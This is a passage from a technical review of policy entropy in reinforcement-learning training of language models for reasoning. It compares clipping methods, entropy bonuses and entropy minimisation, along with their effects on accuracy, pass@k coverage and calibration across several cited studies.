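Researchers can also keep entropy up through their choice of training responses and problems. He and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1 for sampling responses during training. At 0.6, entropy was very low from the start on mathematics and soon became very low on programming, and learning was slower. At 1, test scores were lower early on but improved more in the end. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, which probably explains part of the difference in starting entropy. With one update per batch, entropy followed much the same curve whether they sampled 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt, and whether they used 16, 32 or 64 prompts per batch.

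Easy prompts should lower entropy faster than hard ones, because Cui and colleagues found higher covariances on easy prompts, where the model's preferred tokens are more often right. The order of the prompts could therefore affect when entropy falls. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders prompts by semantic entropy, a measure designed for detecting errors, and treats disagreement between sampled answers as a sign of difficulty. The method also includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, so the ordering may not be the cause of any effect on entropy.

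DAPO and Skywork-OR1 remove prompts that a model always or never solves. Before training its 7-billion-parameter model, the Skywork team discarded 32% of the mathematics problems because all 16 attempts were right and 21% because all were wrong. Filtering keeps differences in reward among the attempts at each prompt, but it does not raise entropy directly.

### A search agent that failed in both directions

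In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes five attempts to train Qwen3-4B as a search agent that answers questions by looking up Wikipedia passages over several turns.

| Version | Method | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No entropy control | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded, and the text became incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Found no stable level |
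| 4 | Clip-Higher | Fell later than in version 1 |
| 5 | Clip-Cov with Clip-Higher | Settled from 0.73 towards 0.64 nats by step 750 |

The first version kept running with no obvious sign of failure, but the responses to each prompt became so similar that their rewards hardly differed, and learning stalled. The bonus in the second version pushed entropy too high. For the third version, one of Verma's tables lists another entropy collapse, while a different table lists a slower explosion.

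Cui and colleagues found a coefficient that kept entropy stable, so Verma's conclusion that a fixed bonus has no stable setting is too general. But Verma's reason, that the pressure on entropy changes during training while the bonus does not, is a good argument for an adaptive coefficient, which none of the five versions used.

The fifth version used the Clip-Cov settings from Cui and colleagues and an upper clipping threshold of 0.28. Its entropy was higher than the first version's starting entropy, with about 2.1 effective choices per token before it began to settle, compared with about 1.2. The fifth version also had a new reward that tied credit for good search behaviour to correct answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Clip-Cov. Entropy also stayed up in a separate run without Clip-Cov, though accuracy moved erratically.

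The fifth version's accuracy is also uncertain. It scored 66.7% on TriviaQA in a test of about 36 questions, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later tests of 500 questions. Verma still ranks it as the best of the five, but reports that its answers got worse later in training even though its entropy had not collapsed.

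## Does keeping entropy up make models reason better?

Keeping policy entropy up does little to improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt. It often helps the model solve more problems at least once in many attempts, although a small set of runs on a Llama model showed the reverse. Where the entropy occurs seems to matter more than how much there is, because only variety among correct solutions is useful. Reinforcement learning can make models overconfident, which may make entropy less useful for detecting their errors.

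### One model trained in 19 ways

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in 19 runs that differed in clipping thresholds, number of updates per batch and method of controlling entropy. After training, they sampled 64 responses at a temperature of 1 to every question in five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows nine of the runs and the model before training. Entropies are in nats, and scores are averages over the five benchmarks.

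| Training | Final entropy | Avg@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Entropy term added to the advantages | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Random clipping of rewarded tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
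| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The highest final entropy was 60 times the lowest, but Avg@64 stayed between 42.2% and 45.7% in all 19 runs. The two most accurate runs had entropies of 0.19 and 0.017 nats. The rank correlation between final entropy and Avg@64 is −0.06, while for Pass@64 it is 0.72. Most of the Pass@64 correlation comes from the runs with very low entropy. Every run that ended above 0.1 nats had a Pass@64 of at least 72%, but among those runs Pass@64 did not rise further with entropy.

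Small differences in this table mean little because each method has a single result, with no spread across random seeds. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, whereas the entropies come from the end of training. The choice of training problems mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 616 problems, one chosen at random and one taken from clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was nearly the same (0.03 and 0.02 nats), but Avg@64 was 41.2% for the random set and 45.1% for the clustered one. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst of the 19 runs.

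*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* found the same pattern in 15 runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that differed only in their clipping thresholds. Entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 on GSM8K but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. The paper also reports three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of three settings. Removing the upper clipping limit, which raises entropy, increased average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, with standard deviations of about 2.7 points across runs. Average accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 38.2%.

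The link between entropy and Pass@64 did not hold when Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Among six runs, the one with the lowest entropy (0.03 nats) had the highest Pass@64, at 58.8%, while the one with the highest entropy (2.18 nats) reached 57.0%. The rank correlation between entropy and Pass@64 was −0.77. Six runs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they are a reason not to assume that the Qwen result applies to other models.

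Results also differed by task. On LiveCodeBench, whose programming problems were unlike the training data, Qwen runs with lower entropy tended to have higher Avg@64, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Plain GRPO with four updates per batch scored 12.4%, while the run with the highest entropy scored 3.6%, the same as the untrained model. This is possibly because one badly chosen token can break a program, and a high-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1 chooses such tokens more often. A lower temperature at test time might have narrowed the gap.

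### Rising accuracy at steady entropy

Cui and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy rises only as entropy falls, so a model whose entropy stays at its starting level should not improve. Jin and colleagues tested this by setting the target of the adaptive entropy bonus to the model's starting entropy of 0.37 nats. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early.

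By the end, average accuracy had risen from 20.4% to 45.4%, with entropy at 0.31 nats. A curve of the form Cui and colleagues proposed, drawn through the start and end of the plain GRPO run, gives only about 25% at that entropy. Accuracy can therefore improve without the loss of entropy seen in uncontrolled runs.

The experiment does not show that extra entropy improved the model's reasoning. Plain GRPO reached 45.0% with about one seventeenth of the entropy. Average entropy could also stay steady while the bonus adds entropy at unimportant tokens and training removes it from important ones.

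### Learning from successes or from failures

Two of the runs in the table excluded tokens based on the sign of their advantage. One excluded every token with a negative advantage, training only on responses that scored above average. This caused the most severe entropy collapse of all 19 runs, and Pass@64 ended slightly below the untrained model's. The other run excluded every token with a positive advantage and had the highest entropy. It kept most of the gain in Pass@64 on mathematics, but its average Pass@64 on the two benchmarks outside mathematics was the lowest of any run.

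Both runs were less accurate than ordinary GRPO on mathematics, so the model evidently benefited from learning from successes and failures together. Jin and colleagues therefore kept both and multiplied the loss of positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the entropy-guided version, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each step $k$ according to the policy entropy $H_k$:

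$$\lambda_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\max(\lambda_k-0.05,\;0) & \text{if } H_k<0.2\\ \min(\lambda_k+0.05,\;1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When entropy is low, the model learns less from its successes, and entropy recovers. Two simpler versions change $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule. One raises it from 0 to 1 over the epochs, and the other keeps it at 0 for the first half of training and raises it steadily in the second half.

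The entropy-guided version held entropy close to its target of 0.2 nats and had the highest Avg@64 of the 19 runs, but its lead over plain GRPO was only 0.7 points, and 0.3 points on Llama. The evidence that the method controls entropy is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

A control experiment raises a similar doubt about Clip-Cov, which cancels the updates of tokens chosen by their covariance scores. Jin and colleagues cancelled the same share of updates but chose the tokens at random from those with positive advantages. With random selection, Avg@64 was 44.9%, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Entropy was lower (0.06 against 0.21 nats), and so was Pass@64 (73.1% against 75.8%), though three AIME problems account for 2.0 of those 2.7 points. Choosing tokens by covariance clearly helped to keep entropy up, but this comparison provides no evidence that it made single attempts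 more accurate.

### Separating useful entropy from useless entropy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* offers an explanation for these weak relationships. A response is either right or wrong, so the chain rule splits sequence entropy into three parts. If $R$ is the outcome and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer,

$$H(Y\mid x)=\underbrace{H(R\mid x)}_{\text{right or wrong}}+\underbrace{p_+\,H(Y\mid R=1,x)}_{\text{variety when right}}+\underbrace{p_-\,H(Y\mid R=0,x)}_{\text{variety when wrong}}$$

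Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and has four equally likely correct responses and sixteen equally likely wrong ones. Its total entropy is 2.77 nats, with 0.69 from whether the response is correct, 0.69 from the variety of correct responses and 1.39 from the variety of wrong ones. If training raises the success rate to 90% and leaves both sets of responses equally varied, the total falls to 1.85 nats. If training instead removes three of the four correct responses but leaves the success rate at 50%, the total falls only to 2.08 nats. The harmless change reduces total entropy more than the harmful one, so judging by total entropy would make the harmless change look worse.

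Policy entropy is simpler to break down. It is the average for right responses times how often they occur, plus the average for wrong responses times how often they occur, with no separate term for uncertainty about whether a response will be right.

Correct responses can also differ in ways that do not matter. Two proofs may use the same method in different words. The framework therefore groups correct responses with valid reasoning by solution strategy, much as semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Writing $Z$ for the strategy and $C$ for the condition that the answer and reasoning are both right,

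$$H(Y\mid C)=\underbrace{H(Z\mid C)}_{\text{strategy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(Y\mid Z,C)\right]}_{\text{variation within a strategy}}$$

The exponential of the strategy entropy gives an effective number of strategies, and strategy retention is this number after training divided by the number before. If a model starts with four equally likely strategies and after training uses one 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, its effective number of strategies falls from 4 to about 2.6, which is a retention of 64%.

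### Six methods compared at two sizes

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* applied this framework to six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through the same 8,000 problems with one random seed. EP-GRPO adjusts advantages using token entropy, and GTPO limits the rise in entropy that penalties can cause. The table reports average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks with greedy decoding, and pass@64 on MATH500. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model.

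| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategy retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1%, 19.5% | 92.8%, 94.8% | 100%, 100% |
| GRPO | 24.4%, 31.7% | 93.0%, 93.0% | 94.2%, 89.6% |
| DAPO | 24.4%, 33.4% | 91.2%, 92.6% | 91.1%, 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8%, 28.6% | 93.2%, none reported | 96.0%, 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4%, 35.7% | 93.6%, 94.0% | 94.8%, 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8%, 31.0% | 93.2%, 94.8% | 99.9%, 96.2% |
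| GTPO | 24.0%, 31.4% | 85.6%, 89.6% | 83.7%, 85.9% |

The methods' accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking, and it changed with model size. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov was the most accurate method and had one of the lowest final entropies. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet it raised greedy accuracy on MATH500 from 48.6% to 61.0% in the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% in the larger one. However, its pass@64 was by far the worst at both sizes.

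The accuracy rankings are fragile because they rest on one attempt at each problem. Clip-Cov's whole lead over GRPO at the smaller model size comes from six competition problems. Its result at the larger size comes from a training step before its accuracy fell almost to zero. Its accuracy at that step is also unclear, because the paper gives its MATH500 score as 72.8% in one place and 60.8% in another.

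Wrong responses had higher average token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. This held when comparing right and wrong responses to the same questions, with 40 to 57 questions per model. The confidence intervals ruled out equality for all but the two models trained with GTPO. Some of the entropy that a method preserves is therefore uncertainty during failed attempts, which does not necessarily help the model find the right answer.

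Training reduced the variety of strategies in every model. Methods that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 over six methods at the smaller model size and 1.0 over five at the larger. Even though they had lost some strategies, four of the six smaller models had slightly higher pass@64 after training than before. Retention did not reliably predict single-attempt accuracy. EP-GRPO retained the most strategies at both sizes but had the lowest average accuracy of the six methods at the smaller size.

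The paper also tested the covariance formula for changes in entropy on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from the 11 runs that did not fail. For each pair, it computed the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits, over the full vocabulary. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell for 42 pairs (95.5%), and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

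This is a strong check on the mathematics, but it cannot predict entropy changes in advance because it needs the logit changes that training has already produced. Jin and colleagues tested the version that replaces those logit changes with advantages and found only weak correlations with the actual changes in entropy. They suggest that this is because the AdamW optimiser does not change the logits in the way the simple derivation assumes. The two results are compatible because entropy closely follows the logits, but advantages alone do not determine how the logits will change.

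All of these results come from one model family, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. The paper did not measure variation within each strategy, so its results don't show how much of the lost entropy came from differences in wording alone. Its correlations between strategy retention and pass@64 are each based on five or six methods, and the paper describes them as exploratory.

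### Can a trained model still solve what the base model could?

If lost entropy narrows a model's range of solutions, the model should do worse when it gets many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

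For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that training made high success rates more common but also increased the number of problems the model never solved.

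They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without creating new ones. As evidence, they report that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explained the loss by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives at a position, good and bad, so it cannot selectively restore a solution that training has made very unlikely.

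### Replies to the coverage result

One reply is that when the base model succeeds only after many attempts, it is often by a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if a response has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, RLVR improved performance at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing also cannot explain the results in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing may matter more on competition problems, where they checked only six or seven cases per model.

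Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what this means. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, and raising the success rate further barely changes it. Training typically samples eight responses per problem. Chen and colleagues argue that once one of the eight is correct, further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256 but continues to narrow the model's distribution.

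This argument is too strong for the hardest problems. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem will occasionally get one right answer in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But the argument fits the later part of the paper's training run. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems for which all eight responses had failed then raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no learning signal from such a group, but in this formulation a wrong answer earns a reward of −1. The training therefore presumably works by making the sampled mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for untried solutions. Ordinary training also made it possible to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but more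 previously solved problems were lost, so a fall in total coverage can hide some new successes.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a much smaller loss from ordinary RLVR, which lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 responses per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and trained it with GRPO. Coverage can therefore grow during training that includes reinforcement learning. But because the teacher supplied new solutions, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and does not contradict their claim about RLVR alone.

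In experiments by Jin and colleagues, 17 of 19 Qwen runs had a higher Pass@64 on mathematics than the untrained model. They sampled at a temperature of 1, whereas Yue and colleagues used 0.6 and up to 1,024 attempts. At a temperature of 1, the untrained model was right only 20% of the time, so 64 attempts may be too few for it to catch up. On IF-Eval, an instruction-following test not used in training, Pass@64 fell in every one of Jin and colleagues' runs, from 80.5% to between 60.9% and 72.9%.

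### Training without entropy collapse

Another test of entropy's role is to compare GRPO with a training method that does not make entropy collapse. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to all the parameters of many copies of a model, score each copy, and move the original towards the noise that earned the highest rewards. To match the computation, the paper used 32 noisy copies per update for evolution strategies and eight responses per prompt for GRPO.

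Three models were trained on GSM8K and evaluated on six tasks. A fourth, the DeepSeek model in the last row, was trained on harder mathematics and evaluated on four mathematics tests. Each cell gives average pass@1 followed by average pass@32.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0%, 80.2% | 42.9%, 79.9% | 41.5%, 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1%, 78.6% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 45.9%, 80.4% |
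| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1%, 83.0% | 61.0%, 81.5% | 59.6%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 49.9%, 78.9% |

GRPO always gave higher pass@1 than evolution strategies but lower pass@32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO models scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training with GRPO on the harder problems raised average pass@32, so GRPO does not always reduce coverage.

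Ba and colleagues tracked token entropy on a set of science questions while training the smallest Qwen model. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under evolution strategies. This fits the view that preserving entropy preserves coverage, but the two methods differ in almost every other respect, and evolution strategies also improved first-attempt accuracy less. Training the DeepSeek model with evolution strategies for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the rest gave a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%, a better balance than either method achieved alone.

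### Overconfidence after training

GRPO can damage a model's calibration without making its decisions worse. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. In one test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

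| Algorithm | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

AUROC measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that did not. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available.

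The cause is GRPO's division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and half of a group's responses give 0.8 while the other half give 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 receives 0.12 more reward than 0.8. If it does not happen, 0.9 receives 0.69 less. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these differences average to a loss of 0.04 for 0.9, so 0.8 is the better forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size, so training favors the forecast that does better in the more common outcome, and the model learns to forecast 0.9. The same thing happens again at higher probabilities.

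This mechanism needs outcomes that vary for the same prompt. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so the mechanism cannot directly explain why Jin and colleagues found a smaller gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses after GRPO. The gap shrank in both Llama and Qwen, though an entropy bonus reduced the effect in Qwen. In Llama, training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less left a larger gap than ordinary GRPO did.

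Neither result directly measures how well entropy detects errors after training. Bereket and Leskovec studied probabilities that the model states in words, not token entropy. A model that always writes "70%" has zero token entropy at that point and can still be perfectly calibrated. Jin and colleagues measured a difference between averages, whereas an AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap. If training halves both the gap and the spread within each group, the AUROC does not change.

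None of these studies compared the AUROC of an entropy-based detector before and after RLVR, so it is only a plausible inference that training makes detection worse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that wrong responses still had higher entropy than right ones after training, but the difference was least certain for GTPO, which had driven entropy almost to zero. Detectors that compare several answers, such as those based on semantic entropy, also miss errors when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Training could make such errors more common, because Yue and colleagues found that it leaves models with more problems they never solve.

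## Why can lowering entropy on purpose also help?

Training a model to be more certain, without showing it any correct answers, can raise its accuracy on reasoning problems. If the model's most likely answer is usually right, making that answer more likely makes single attempts more accurate. The gains appear early in training and mostly in Qwen models, and some of them come from better formatting. With longer training, accuracy usually falls while the model grows more confident in its mistakes.

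### Rewarding certainty about tokens

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 60,000 mathematics and programming prompts without using the answers. They tried three objectives:

- EM-FT, a form of fine-tuning, samples one response and directly lowers the token entropy at each position.
- EM-RL-sequence uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the whole response, $\ln p(y\mid x)$, as the reward.
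- EM-RL-token uses minus the response's summed token entropy, $-\sum_t H_t$, as the reward.

By the chain rule, both rewards average to minus the sequence entropy, but they can train the model differently. Suppose a response to the Australian question ends right after the city. EM-RL-sequence then gives Canberra a reward of −0.36 and Melbourne −2.30, so it favours the likelier city. EM-RL-token gives every city −0.80, so the model learns nothing. It can only favour tokens that make later text more predictable. EM-FT still works here because it directly changes the probabilities at that position.

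The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the programming runs from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. RLOO, like GRPO, learns from correct answers.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6% | 26.4% |
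| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |

EM-FT needed about one thirteenth as much computation as the reinforcement learning methods, though it barely helped with programming. Agarwal and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning runs early, based on a validation set, so these scores would not show any later decline.

### Rewarding agreement about the answer

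*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, a method that lowers semantic entropy instead. EMPO samples several responses to a question and clusters them by the meaning of their final answers, ignoring the reasoning. Each response's reward is the share of responses in its cluster. If ten responses split 7, 2 and 1, the rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and GRPO's formula turns them into advantages of +0.65, −1.38 and −1.79.

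The average of this reward is the sum of the squared cluster probabilities, which rises as the answers concentrate on one meaning. By maximising this sum, EMPO minimises semantic entropy only approximately. EMPO also skips questions with very high semantic entropy, where the most common answer is unreliable, and those with very low semantic entropy, where more training could make the model overconfident.

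EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO using correct answers. The later conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.

The next table shows the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 base models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The third column gives each untrained model's score with five worked examples in its prompt.

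| Model size | Untrained | Untrained, five examples | EMPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| 7 billion | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 14 billion | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Five examples produced at least 70% of EMPO's gain at every model size without any training. The smallest model initially scored below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Much of the improvement on this test therefore probably came from learning how to respond.

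### Lowering entropy while decoding

EM-INF, also from Agarwal and colleagues, lowers entropy without changing the model's parameters. Before sampling each token, it adjusts the logits with 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent on the token entropy. It stops at an entropy of 0.1 to 0.5, because going further would amount to greedy decoding. In the Australian example, a first step of size 1 raises Canberra's logit by 0.31 and lowers Sydney's by 0.16 and Melbourne's by 0.15.

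Unlike lowering the temperature, this procedure can reorder the less likely tokens, although the most likely token stays the same. Reordering requires fairly large steps, because two tokens with equal logits always change by the same amount.

EM-INF raised the average mathematics scores of three instruction-tuned models by 1.5 to 2.2 points. A simpler method, which lowers the temperature until entropy reaches a target, scored higher than EM-INF on two of the three. Ordinary sampling in this comparison used a temperature of 0.1, which is already close to greedy decoding. Both methods move even closer to greedy decoding but scored higher than greedy decoding itself, so sharpening does not fully explain their gains. Some of the difference may be due to chance.

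On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, compared with 9.2% for GPT-4o. These scores are consistent with Qwen solving three of 65 problems without EM-INF and seven with it, and GPT-4o solving six.

### When sharpening helps and when it hurts

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based on a model's own certainty sharpen its initial distribution. Their main example is majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to responses that agree with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose that answer has probability $p$, and training includes a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. If the model fully optimises this reward before voting again, the probability becomes

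$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor, whether those answers are right or wrong. The table applies the formula with $\beta=1$ to two problems. In the first, the right answer starts at 60% and one wrong answer has the other 40%. In the second, the right answer starts at 30%, one wrong answer at 50% and another at 20%.

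| Rounds | Problem 1: right answer | Problem 1: entropy | Problem 2: right answer | Problem 2: leading wrong answer | Problem 2: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.67 | 30% | 50% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 16% | 73% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 7% | 88% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.14 | 3% | 95% | 0.22 |

Entropy over the answers falls on both problems, but accuracy rises only on the first. Average accuracy rises from 45% to about 50%. With unlimited rounds, it would reach exactly 50%, the share of problems on which the original model's most likely answer was right. Sharpening can therefore make a single attempt as accurate as a majority vote of the original model, but no more accurate unless what the model learns on one problem helps it on others.

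*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that self-training should keep helping as long as majority votes are more accurate than single responses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Real training takes smaller steps, and with only a few votes a less likely answer sometimes wins. He, Zuo and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

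Another of their experiments does not fit the single-problem formula. They trained the model on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The model could not have learned the right answers from those votes. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that sharpening can carry over to problems where the answers the model is confident in are more often right.

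### How much of the gain is formatting?

A grader that looks for the final answer in a box marks a correct solution wrong if the box is missing. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to be more certain and kept separate counts for formatting and correctness on MATH500 during training.

| Updates | Right answers in any format | Right answers in the right format |
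|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 235 | 261 |

The last row must contain an error, since the first count should include the second. The table's separate entries imply a total of 261 right answers after 40 updates, but either figure leads to the same conclusion. After the first 20 updates, the model gave no more right answers than before, but almost all of them were in the required format. It then lost at least 28 right answers over the next 20 updates.

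Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" also fell from 0.7% to 0.3% of this model's output by update 40. These words often have high token entropy, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this first stops the model from rambling, so it can finish within the length limit, and later makes it commit to an answer too soon.

They also blended a Qwen base model with its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends that started with a policy entropy of at least 0.49 nats improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved. Instruction-tuned models already follow the required format, so they have less room to improve.

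### Why do Qwen models benefit most?

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Entropy minimisation raised its average score by less than one point, while RLOO with correct answers raised it by six. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on predicting individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Its accuracy started at 65.9% and reached at most 66.3%.

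Qwen models can improve even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One possible reason is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other possible explanations are that clipping amplifies the model's existing tendencies, or that stronger models benefit more in general. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that Qwen-Math's baseline score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

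Raising entropy can also help the same model family. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes an experiment in which an entropy bonus, with no reward for correctness, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 score by 27.4%. If both raising and lowering entropy improve a model, lower entropy cannot explain all of the improvement.

Contamination does not fully explain the gains either. To rule it out, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* uses a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of test problems. Minimising entropy on a single unlabelled prompt for about ten gradient steps still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming. Such brief training can hardly teach new mathematics, and the paper describes the effect as reshaping the output distribution.

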